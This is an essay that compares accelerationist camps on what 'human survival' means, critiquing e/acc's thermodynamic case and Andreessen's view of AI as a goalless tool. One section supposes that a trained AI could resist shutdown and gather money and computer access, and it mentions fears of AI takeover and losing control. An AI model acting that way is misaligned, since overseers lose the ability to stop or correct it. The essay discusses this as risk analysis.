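# How accelerationist camps differ on whether human survival matters

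## The camps and the different meanings of human survival

Accelerationism, as the technology industry has used the term since 2022, is the view that technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), should go faster. Accelerationists agree that delay does great harm, but they disagree about what progress is for. Some want it because it makes human lives longer and richer. Others want more intelligence in the universe and care little whether it is human, and a few think that machines should succeed humanity. The disagreement hardly shows in discussions of drug approvals or cheap energy. It becomes clear in discussions of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because such a system might be able to run a civilization with no people in it.

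"Accelerationist" also describes a violent far-right current with different aims. When Australia's security agency raised the country's terrorism threat level in August 2024, its head listed "accelerationists" among the likely sources of an attack. *The No-Human Future*, an essay on both currents, treats them as flatly contradictory. What follows covers only the technologists.

### The four camps

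Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users and a tweet from the best known of them, "Beff Jezos". He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Members want technology and AI to develop as fast as possible, with markets rather than governments choosing the direction. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, many of whom fear a catastrophe from AI. In December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and a second founder, "Bayeslord", had set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles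 and tenets* (2022). Members call e/acc leaderless, according to Studio Dirt, although Verdon's account had about 67,000 followers when Forbes named him.

Market techno-optimism is the view that free markets and new technology are the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow them. Its most prominent advocate is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) traces the path from his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" to his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. Andreessen believes the human population could reach 50 billion and then keep growing on other planets (quoted in Jones, 2023). He and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their online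 profiles, and Andreessen called Verdon's account a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Several newspapers later treated the manifesto as an e/acc document, assuming that Andreessen and Verdon want the same thing.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in November 2023, a month after the manifesto. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, described his 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", as a response to Andreessen. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He recommended d/acc to e/acc readers as a more selective version of what they already believed. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has taken up the idea in a programme called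 def/acc, which 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, promoted alongside its interview with Buterin. An Ethereum conference held a d/acc day in November 2024, with themes from biological defence to longevity, where Buterin (2024) made the case for d/acc in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*. He and Verdon have also debated each other in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

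The remaining camp is more a position than a movement. Succession means that AI takes over from humanity as the main bearer of intelligence and power, whether or not any humans survive. Successionists hold that this would be good or right, not merely likely. Rich Sutton, a well-known AI researcher, has publicly argued for this view. *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, presents him as urging people to begin succession planning. The position draws on Nick Land, the English philosopher whose 1990s writings also influenced much of e/acc, though on the think tank's reading Land considers it beside the point whether the outcome is good.

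All four camps are loose groups that outsiders know through manifestos, posts and interviews, and people move between them easily. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, wrote a friendly reply to Andreessen's manifesto and a year later joined Buterin and Dourado on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

A founder's view is poor evidence of what a follower thinks. Verdon and Bayeslord wrote that only "parts of e/acc" are posthumanist, and gave Verdon as the example. The Foundation for American Innovation essay suggests that e/acc has few true believers and that for most adherents it is a declaration of optimism in which AI remains a tool for people. That is an impression rather than a count, but it fits reporting in The New Atlantis, which found that many of the technologists who took up the label do not work on AI. Some added it to their profiles as a sign of solidarity, so its presence there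 says little about their opinion of human extinction. The founders' statements do not always match their notes either, since both have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare.

### Five things that might survive

Nearly everyone in these camps would say they want humanity to continue in some form, but "human survival" can mean at least five different things.

The plainest meaning of human survival is that the biological species, *Homo sapiens*, continues to exist. This is a modest condition, since a few thousand people on a reserve would satisfy it, and the species can last even though every individual eventually dies.

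To someone who is afraid of dying, human survival means that people alive now go on living. A cure for ageing would serve that aim but do nothing in particular for the species. Uploading, which means transferring a mind to a computer, might serve it too, but only if the uploaded mind is the same person and not a new person with the same memories.

Human survival can also mean that humans keep control over what happens. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of that control, with or without extinction. Buterin (2025), in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese version of his follow-up essay, names irreversible disempowerment alongside outright disaster as a danger of building superintelligence in the wrong way. Andreessen was also writing about control when he declared that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This meaning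 of survival leaves open which humans have control, so it would include rule by a dictator with an army of obedient machines.

Human survival can also mean that human values, such as kindness or curiosity, last in beings of any kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is close to this position. He has counted the replacement of biological intelligence by machines that lack consciousness as one type of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He objects there to the lack of consciousness, not to the machines. Consciousness can only be a minimum requirement, however, because a conscious being may be cruel.

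Finally, human survival could mean that our descendants last, whatever they are made of. Descent depends on origin, not on shared values. A machine that people designed and trained could count as their descendant yet care about nothing they cared about. Aliens might also share our values without having descended from us.

The hope that values or descendants will last in machines depends on substrate independence, the claim that minds can run on materials other than biological tissue without losing what matters about them. If the claim is false, uploads might be only detailed records of people.

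The camps also label one another transhumanist or posthumanist. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to change and extend themselves, so that whatever comes next develops from existing people. Posthumanism, in this debate, is the view that the future need not belong to humans or to anything closely resembling them. Verdon and Bayeslord distinguished the two by their attachment to biology, writing that e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate, "in contrast to transhumanism". Émile Torres, a critic of both, objected in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either. The article's quotations support this objection, including the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander its legacy.

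The two camps are easier to tell apart by where they want the new beings to come from. A transhumanist typically wants existing people to change into them, whereas a posthumanist can be content with minds that engineers build from scratch. Even this distinction is blurry, because the transhumanists whom Torres describes want to "create or become" a new species, and they could create one without becoming part of it.

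If uploaded minds ran the solar system some centuries from now and no biological humans remained, the human species would be extinct. Some people alive today would have survived if the uploads began as scans of them and a scan carries a person over. If a scan is only a copy, everyone alive today would have died. Whether humans had kept control would depend on whether an upload counts as a human being, which the facts of the scenario don't settle. Human values would probably last at first, because a faithful copy of a mind has the same values, but minds that can edit themselves may not keep them for long. Humanity would certainly have descendants, since every mind in the system would go back to a human one.

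Small changes to the story change the answers. If the uploads are instead machines that engineers trained from scratch, nobody now alive survives on any theory of personal identity, and whether humanity has descendants depends on what counts as a child. If a billion people still live comfortably on Earth in the machines' care, the species survives but human control does not. Two observers could agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

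### Forecast, value and policy

Disputes about succession also go wrong when people confuse forecasts, value judgements and policies. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a value judgement is a claim about whether that would be good or bad. A policy is a proposal for action, which in this debate usually means speeding up or slowing down.

In a passage from his talk quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, Sutton makes both a forecast and a value judgement. He forecasts that intelligent machines are "a near-term inevitability" and could displace humans from existence. His value judgement is that this is no cause for great alarm, because the machines would be humanity's progeny. An example of a policy is the request in the open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that AI laboratories stop developing systems more powerful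 than GPT-4 for at least six months.

A forecast about AI does not by itself justify a policy or a value judgment. The think tank's essay calls e/accs and "AI doomers" two sides of the same coin because both expect a rapid explosion of machine intelligence that could soon end humanity, yet e/accs want to speed it up and doomers want to stop it. Even if AI will replace people, it doesn't follow that anyone should be glad of it. Torres and the think tank's essay both accuse the e/acc founders of this mistake, which philosophers call deriving an "ought" from an "is". They say the founders infer the direction in which people should push the universe from the direction in which physics supposedly pushes it.

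People can also support the same policy while disagreeing about whether humans should survive. Verdon, as Truthdig quotes him, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities, at "zero or near zero". Anyone who believes that can oppose a pause in AI development out of ordinary concern for human beings. A person who expects machines to replace humanity, and welcomes it, will oppose the same pause, and their lobbying would look identical. Others share an ideal but disagree about the risk. Torres describes accelerationists and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, as parties to a family dispute, with almost the same picture of the ideal future and very different estimates of whether AI will kill everyone first. A strong enough forecast can also make people's values irrelevant in practice. Sam Altman,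 the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that the growing hold of algorithms over people "probably cannot be stopped", and if he was right, wanting to stop it makes no practical difference.

The questions in the table are therefore mainly about values, and they include a forecast or a policy only where a camp's answer seems to depend on one. A camp could answer no in every row and still want something to last. Verdon aims to minimize the existential risk to "life itself, as a whole," which is not one of the five.

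| What lasts | e/acc founders | Market techno-optimists | d/acc writers | Successionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biological species | Would its end be a loss? | Must the future billions be biological? | Is a surviving species enough? | Should machines leave room for it? |
| People alive now | Does speed serve them or only what comes later? | Who gains within a lifetime? | Would uploading save them? | What do successors owe them? |
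| Human control | Should anyone steer? | What keeps people the masters? | How much control, and in whose hands? | Is giving it up right, or only unavoidable? |
| Human values | Does anything count besides growth? | Do markets carry values forward? | Can people keep their values inside the machine? | Must successors share any of them? |
| Descendants of any material | Does descent from humans matter? | Are AIs tools or heirs? | Must they grow out of existing people? | What makes a machine a child? |

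## The e/acc founders and their indifference to biology

In their July 2022 text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and come to human survival only near the end of their argument. They admit that the text is a set of hurried bullet points, but the points form a chain of reasoning.

Verdon and Bayeslord start with matter that has a steady supply of energy from outside, such as the chemicals on a planet orbiting a star. They say such matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy (the energy available to do work) and convert it to entropy (roughly, disorder). They took this idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. They regard life as one case of it, because an organism stays alive by consuming free energy and its offspring consume more.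 They see intelligence as a faster version, since an animal that can spot patterns finds resources that others miss. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in much the same way. They therefore consider capitalism a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources towards the meta-organisms most useful to civilization. In a footnote, they credit Land with a similar idea.

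The founders then advise people to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean helping the physical tendency towards larger and cleverer civilizations that extract more energy. Most free energy lies away from Earth, and they think intelligence can spread to the stars only by moving out of biological bodies. They consider working towards this among the best things anyone can do for the growth of civilization, and therefore have "no particular allegiance" to biology.

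This argument gives human survival no weight of its own, though it does not require humans to die. In this view, people matter only because they contribute to the growth of intelligence, so a machine that contributed more would matter more.

### What the physics supports

England's work builds on the Crooks relation, a well-established result about small systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. Imagine a folded molecule in warm water. An experimenter pulls it open and then lets it close by running the same procedure backwards. The water jostles the molecule at random, so the work varies from one pull to the next. The relation is

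P(W) / P′(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

P(W) is the probability that opening the molecule takes an amount of work W, and P′(−W) is the probability that closing it gives the same amount back. ΔF is the free energy difference between the open and closed molecule. T is the temperature of the water and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of one random jostle. W − ΔF is the wasted work. If 10 kT is wasted, the ratio P(W)/P′(−W) is about 22,000, so a process that wastes a lot of energy is very hard to undo.

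The Crooks relation compares a process with its own reversal, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord need to compare two different futures. England worked out a comparison of that kind. For a system that could go from its present state to outcome 1 or to outcome 2, it comes to

p₁ / p₂ = exp[−(E₁ − E₂) / kT] × (R₁ / R₂) × (A₂ / A₁)

The two p's are the probabilities of the outcomes and the two E's are their energies. R is the probability that the system would return from an outcome to its starting state if everything ran backwards, and it is high when no large barrier separates the two. A is the average of exp(−W/kT) over all the routes to an outcome, and it is small when those routes reliably absorb a lot of work from outside. The founders are therefore partly right, because an outcome that absorbs a lot of energy along the way gains an advantage that grows exponentially with the work absorbed.

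But they ignore the rest of the formula. An outcome can be rare even if the routes to it absorb a lot of work, because its own energy is high or a barrier blocks the way. The formula also counts the energy a system absorbs while it changes, not how well the new form can absorb energy later. When a loud note shatters a wine glass, the glass absorbs energy and breaks into fragments that no longer resonate with the note, so they are worse at capturing its energy.

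England's 2013 result on self-replication doesn't close the gap either. It gives the minimum heat a replicator must release to copy itself at a given rate relative to the rate at which copies break down. A replicator can release far more heat than that without copying itself any faster, just as a badly tuned engine burns more petrol without making the car go faster.

There is also nothing in these results about intelligence. In December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon called life "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy" and pointed out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass. So does a wildfire, which can burn in an afternoon what the animals of a forest would take decades to eat. If the measure is how quickly something produces entropy, the fire does better than the forest. Verdon could answer that a fire burns out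 while living things look for more fuel. That is a good answer, but it changes the measure from how fast something uses energy to how long it lasts, and the two can conflict.

A more modest claim still holds: things that gather resources and copy themselves well tend to become common, at least until circumstances change. This is natural selection, which needs no theorem about heat and gives no reason to expect that the winners will be clever or made of silicon. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that compares views on the end of humanity, similarly concluded that the founders' use of England's work might be interesting with proper support but did not yet have it.

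Verdon and Bayeslord also use Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to argue for free markets. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that regulation slows improvement by reducing variety. The theorem covers only differences that offspring inherit, but a bigger difficulty for anyone who cares about human survival is that the average can rise simply because humans become a smaller share of the whole. If half of an economy is human activity growing by 1 per cent a year and the other half is machine activity growing by 41 per cent, average growth is 21 per cent in the first year and about 24 per cent in the next, although neither half has sped up. Humans need not be worse off in this example, since their half is still growing. They would be if the two halves had to compete for the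 same land or electricity, yet average fitness would still rise.

### From physics to ethics

Even if the founders' physics were entirely correct, the charge that they derive an "ought" from an "is" would stand. A reader illustrated this in a comment under their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, and who spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The doctor's ecology may be accurate, but it gives the woman's family no reason to accept her death.

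Connor Leahy, an AI-safety campaigner who then ran the company Conjecture, pressed the same objection when he debated Verdon in early 2024 on Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode titled *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Leahy asked whether growth was what Verdon ultimately cared about, and said that he himself valued things like happiness and friendship. Verdon replied that evolution had put those preferences into people. Leahy thought this was beside the point, because explaining why people value friendship does not settle whether they should keep valuing it.

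Verdon's most persuasive reply appeals to what people already want, rather than to the will of the universe. He told Fridman that "the options are to grow or die", and he now says "accelerate or die". A society that stops growing will lose ground to those that don't, and an asteroid will eventually come that only an advanced civilization could deflect. So anyone who wants anything to last has a reason to speed up. Because the argument starts from an existing desire, it does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

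But the argument no longer supports indifference to biology. Verdon develops it in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu that dates from about June 2026, judging by the news they discuss. He tells listeners to use technology for their family, their company, their clan or whatever else they want to see persist. Someone who follows this advice and wants the human species to persist would ask whether each technology makes human survival more likely, and might decide that some machines should come later or not at all.

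He also replies to effective altruists who want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. Pain and pleasure, he told Manifold, are rough signals that an organism is in danger or doing well. Maximizing the signal leads to slot machines and drugs. He would rather measure persistence itself, and proposes using the amount of energy a civilization captures, as the Kardashev scale does. He argues that this standard comes from the equations of physics, while suffering is "not even an objective thing".

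This is a reasonable complaint about the crudest kind of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, but it is a weaker defence of energy capture. Physicists can measure a civilization's energy use precisely, but they can also measure its concrete output precisely, and nobody proposes that as the purpose of life. His appeal to evolution also undermines his argument. In the same interview, he explains people's attachment to their own genes as a bias produced by natural selection. If that is a reason to discount the attachment, it is an equally good reason to discount the wish to persist, which natural selection also produced. He needs a reason to keep the wish while discounting the attachment, and physics doesn't provide one.

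Verdon sometimes falls back on the claim that progress is a law of nature and that people can't stop it. Yet he also puts a lot of effort into warning that his opponents may stop it, and he believes in what he calls hyperstition, the idea that a belief about the future helps bring that future about. If he is right about hyperstition, the outcome depends partly on what people hope for. It then makes sense to ask which future they should hope for, and that question can't be answered with a forecast.

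### Zombies, geocentrism and forks

The founders don't think a future without biological humans would be empty. They suggest that consciousness emerges on its own once intelligence passes a certain scale, in a kind of phase transition, like water turning to ice. They add that we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences, which have no inner experience, because conscious rivals would outcompete them. This claim is important because Bostrom's objection to machine successors applies only to unconscious ones.

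Verdon and Bayeslord give no evidence for the claim. The best case for it is probably that evolution produced conscious brains even though brains use a lot of energy, so consciousness presumably does something useful. That may be true of animals without being true of machines. Flapping is useful to birds, for example, but aircraft that don't flap are faster.

It is also unclear what the founders mean by a zombie. Philosophers usually use the word for a being that behaves exactly as a conscious one would. Competition rewards behaviour, so a zombie of that kind would do as well as its conscious twin. If the founders mean instead that unconscious machines would behave differently and less well, they have made an empirical prediction, and they need to say which abilities require consciousness. Their own examples count against that prediction. They class companies, states and capitalism as forms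 of intelligence that compete successfully, yet few people believe that a company feels anything. Chess programs also beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing the game.

Even the sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), which agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, expected that explaining how life and consciousness arise would take new physics. Verdon now seems less certain too. He told Manifold that the question of whether machines are conscious was only just "getting closer to serious". If so, it is hard to see how he could have known in 2022 that unconscious machines would lose.

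The founders' favourite comparison is with geocentrism, the old belief that the Sun and planets revolve around the Earth. In 2022 they predicted that people would one day look back on attachment to the human form in the same way. Verdon repeated the comparison when speaking to Fridman in 2023, and in 2026 he said that criticizing e/acc for neglecting humans was like yelling at Galileo. He has a point about intelligence, since human minds are only one of many possible kinds, and his own field of quantum computing deals with calculations that no brain could perform.

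However, geocentrism was a mistake about where things are, and astronomers who gave it up went on caring what happened to the Earth. Someone can want humanity to survive without believing that humans are at the centre of anything. Verdon himself appealed to human wellbeing when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a correct view of the heavens had given people satellites that warn them of solar flares, and that a less human-centred view of intelligence could likewise be "a massive benefit to our wellbeing".

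The remaining claim is that human intelligence and civilization would never have emerged if every species in our ancestry had been scared of forks, meaning new species that branch off from it. This is true, and a fair warning against treating the present human form as final. But it reflects only the survivors' perspective. The Neanderthals also shared a branch with us, and they went extinct. If they could have foreseen this, they would have had good reason to object, and it would have been little comfort that *Homo sapiens* would be pleased with the outcome.

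A fork does not have to end the older line. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, and both are alive today. The history of life therefore doesn't show whether a new kind of mind would live alongside humans or replace them. It also includes no case of a species building its own rival on purpose when it could have decided not to. The founders treat caution about forks as a wish to freeze civilization in its present state, but a person can want some changes and oppose others.

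### What Verdon has said since 2022

Since 2022 Verdon has spoken more warmly about biology and offered more reasons for acceleration that would appeal to people who care about humans, but he has not made human survival a condition of progress. Bayeslord's position is less clear, because support for aligning AI with human welfare is compatible with several views about what should happen to the species in the long run. Turing Church reported in December 2023 that Verdon had described e/acc as a framework others can fork, so people can adopt the label and add an attachment to humanity that its founders left out.

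Fridman interviewed Verdon that month, shortly after Forbes had revealed who he was, and asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that humanity "may dilute" itself with many AI workers, but that people would gain prosperity by augmenting themselves with AI. He said augmented humans would exist alongside AI with no link to biology. He added that whatever arrangement of matter or information leads to the most growth "will be where we converge". His forecast of coexistence is compatible with this rule only if humans keep contributing to growth, and he did not say what should happen if they stopped.

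Fridman pressed him on this with an argument from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks agrees that AI development resembles evolution, but warns that natural selection may favour AIs over people and so lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them, and that markets do the same with AI because companies run only the systems customers find useful. He thought humans working with AI would be a powerful combination and doubted that AI alone would eliminate it.

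This is Verdon's most serious defence of human prospects, and it may well describe the present market. But the selection works in our favour only while humans are the customers. Dogs became friendly because people controlled their food and breeding. If AI systems came to do most of the buying as well as most of the work, they would select for whatever was useful to them. Verdon's claim was about the AIs that people run "right now".

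In the same conversation he gave a reason for acceleration that does not appear in the 2022 notes, a "responsibility to the future humans" whom a larger civilization could support. He also named the concentration of AI power in a few hands as one of the biggest existential risks, since a government and a few companies could use it to rule over everyone else. Although these concerns are about people, he also asked why free speech should belong only to biological intelligences, and he described e/acc as an appreciation of life and consciousness that isn't centred on humanity. He declined to estimate the chance that AI kills most or all humans because he thought the future too chaotic to calculate. That is more cautious than the "zero or near zero" he has given elsewhere, and it is hard to reconcile with his confidence, in the same answer, that the laws of physics point towards growth.

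Verdon was more accommodating in his debate with Leahy a few weeks later. After some resistance, he granted that there might be technologies society should ban, though he thought it far too early to restrict AI.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved from entropy to persistence. Verdon told Manifold that he wanted to maximize the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it holds together, and that he was preparing papers with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston argues that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. They do this by minimizing what he calls free energy, a measure of how badly an organism's expectations fit what it senses. This is different from the free energy in the Crooks relation, which is a capacity to do work. Verdon says that the two are connected, since a creature that predicts well can find more fuel. That is plausible, but it makes the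 theory a claim about how organisms behave, which is far from the theorem that he and Bayeslord started with.

The new emphasis is gentler, because a civilization that lasts sounds more attractive than one that burns energy quickly. It still leaves open who belongs to that civilization. Verdon said he wanted a morality that disregards what a mind is made of, and that he was interested in aligning human culture with the "persistence of machines" as well as aligning machines with people. He hoped for a symbiosis in which neither side is a parasite on the other. He was also unenthusiastic about immortality for people now alive. He favours longer lives but remarked that if living forever were the best strategy, evolution would already have made us immortal.

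At the same time, he insisted that nobody has to "leave our brains behind". He called biology "totally underexplored", noting that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts, and he hoped that AI would help people engineer longer-lived and more intelligent descendants. He said that anyone who believes in the biological substrate should accelerate it. This is a real change of tone from 2022, when he and Bayeslord called staying anchored to the human form counter-productive. But he was treating biology as one promising technology among several, to be kept for as long as it performs well.

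Verdon has partly admitted to telling engineers one thing and the public another. He said on Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" and that, because social media rewarded extremes, he took the position furthest from the prevailing one, even where his own opinions might lie in between. That is a good reason not to treat his tweets as a guide to what he believes, but he has also expressed his indifference to biology in long interviews under his own name, often within minutes of saying something reassuring about people. Government was the one subject on which he said his views had evolved. He used to want no central control and now accepts a little. Decentralization was also a theme of his 2026 debate with Buterin, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on the a16z crypto show.

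*Unpicking Extinction* quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, proposed a way to settle what Verdon believes. He invited Verdon to predict that almost any AI would care about other minds for their own sake, and to add that he would back off if someone convinced him otherwise. The second statement matters most because it would commit Verdon to requiring human survival rather than only expecting it. Hsu came close to asking for that commitment in 2026, when he described people who are attached to their ape-like bodies and for whom nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said he understood, explained how natural selection had given them that feeling, and advised them to step outside the game and look at it impartially. A little later he listed the possible futures: humans who stay as they are and die out, humans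 who re-engineer their biology, humans who merge with machines, and machines with no tie to humans at all. He expected all of them to happen somewhere and said he was "at peace" with that.

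## Market techno-optimists and the claim that technology serves people

Verdon can contemplate machines with no tie to humans and feel at peace. Marc Andreessen, by contrast, defends acceleration because he thinks it is good for people. He argued this in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay a16z published in June 2023. Four months later, he restated it as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where many sentences begin "We believe". Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) compared the manifesto to a religious catechism. The comparison is fair for the beliefs about AI, since most of the arguments for them are in the June essay rather than in the manifesto.

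### What progress is for

Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He treats growth as a means to other goods, such as more knowledge and higher well-being. He argues that when technology lets people make more with less, prices fall and everyone who buys things becomes richer. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society.

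Like Verdon, Andreessen wants civilization to use vastly more energy, but he values energy as a way to support more people and give them better lives, not as the measure of success. He would bring everyone up to the consumption of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. He measures abundance by falling prices, which matter only if there are people to buy things.

Andreessen also thinks the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" and wants it to hold 50 billion people. He follows the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because more people have more ideas and so produce more technology. This is a weak reason for wanting humans to survive, since it is equally a reason to prefer machines if they have better ideas. The e/acc founders' argument has the same problem. Andreessen must also believe that human lives are worth having whether or not they are productive.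 He seems to believe this, since he wants to make everyone rich and counts depopulation among his enemies, but he never argues for it, and most of his readers would accept it without an argument.

He also wants people to do more than survive. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals farmed by the state, when they are meant to be useful and proud. He is less clear about what will count as a person. He writes that technology "opens the space of what it can mean to be human" and that its ultimate mission is to advance "life", which would include much more than *Homo sapiens*. Yet when he describes people becoming "technological supermen", he means that they gain a technical education and practical skills.

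Andreessen's moral urgency comes from deaths that he says AI could prevent, such as those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by blocking AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

### A tool without goals

None of this shows that people would survive the arrival of superintelligence, which Andreessen takes for granted because he thinks AI is a tool. In the a16z essay he describes it as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code. In his view it has no goals because it isn't alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He repeated the point on a podcast, Aarthi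 and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, where he compared fear of AI with the fear of nuclear weapons that he believes stalled nuclear power for 50 years.

If AI is a tool in human hands, more of it gives people more of what they want, and only its misuse needs watching. On this premise, Andreessen can care about human survival and still pay it almost no attention. In the manifesto, he even lists "existential risk" first among the names of what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

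He is right that AI has not been through animal evolution. There is no reason to assume that it fears death or craves status, though some frightening stories about it do. But something can pursue a goal without being alive. A guided missile has no desires, yet it corrects its course whenever its target turns, which is enough to endanger the pilot it is chasing. Engineers train AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, and a system with a long task will usually do better if it stays switched on and has money and access to other computers. It could therefore seek all of these without a survival instinct, and it could harm people without being hostile to them.

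Calling AI "math and code" does not settle whether it could have goals. People have plans, even though no molecule in their nerve cells wants anything. Owning software also does not guarantee control over it. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour when its software, which had no goals, began sending orders that nobody intended and the firm could not stop it in time.

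Andreessen asks those who fear AI for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when danger is near. That is a reasonable demand, but he offers no test of his own claim, which covers every AI anyone will ever build. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving a system a task, putting a rule or a shutdown command in its way, and watching whether it gets around the obstacle. If capable systems often did so, his comparison of AI to a toaster would be a poor one.

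Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives. Borrowing a distinction from the history of Prohibition, he divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, and he says some people are paid to be doomers. His own motives could be questioned too, because his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. But a financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and Andreessen himself says both groups' arguments deserve consideration on their merits.

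Several people who build the most capable AI systems now reject the claim that technology serves people, at least for the systems they expect to build next. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned in 2026 that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI and should not accept a "handover" of society to it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes similar warnings that September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the whole internet in six to twelve months. Andreessen had argued in 2023 that such people confess guilt to claim credit for something momentous, and that one should watch what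 they do, not what they say. His argument may explain why some of them talk so dramatically, but it is not evidence that they are wrong about AI.

Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill other people. Andreessen agrees that misuse is a real danger. But if so, the premise that AI is a tool without goals cannot by itself make survival safe, because a hydrogen bomb has no goals either. His first remedy is the law, since making a bioweapon is already a crime. Prosecution is of little use after an attack that destroys the courts, so his argument depends mostly on his second remedy, which is to use AI for defence against computer attacks, diseases and terrorists. This requires defence to keep up with attack. He says he has "no question" that a world which put its effort into defensive AI would be much safer than today's, but gives no reason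 to expect defenders to win.

### What would follow if AI had goals

If a future AI pursued goals that its owners did not choose and could not change, more of it would not be better by Andreessen's standard, which is human welfare. He argues that delaying AI loses lives, but he would then also have to count the lives lost by developing it too quickly.

Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would cost 6 million lives. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

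6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075

or about 1 in 1,300. Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2 per cent. If he was right, a year's delay would need to remove only about a twenty-seventh of that risk. Anyone who also counts the 50 billion people Andreessen hopes for will set the threshold lower still. The calculation leaves open whether a delay would reduce the risk at all, and an accelerationist who accepted the danger would do best to argue about that. But someone who calls it murder to hold back a life-saving machine can hardly choose a milder word for releasing a lethal one.

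Andreessen's argument about China also assumes that people can control the most powerful AI systems. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all, because China's rulers would use AI to control their population and export that system of control to other countries. He concludes that the United States must win the race. If nobody can control the most powerful systems, winning would not give either government the dominance he describes.

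He argues that AI is so easy to build that stopping it would take a world government with power over every computer, which would destroy the society it was meant to protect. This is a serious objection to a total ban, but it gives no reason to develop AI faster. It also has less force for the largest systems, which need chips and electricity on a scale that is much harder to hide than code.

If technology turned out not to be a tool that serves people, Andreessen would have to choose between human welfare and acceleration. Verdon would not face that choice because he never made one depend on the other.

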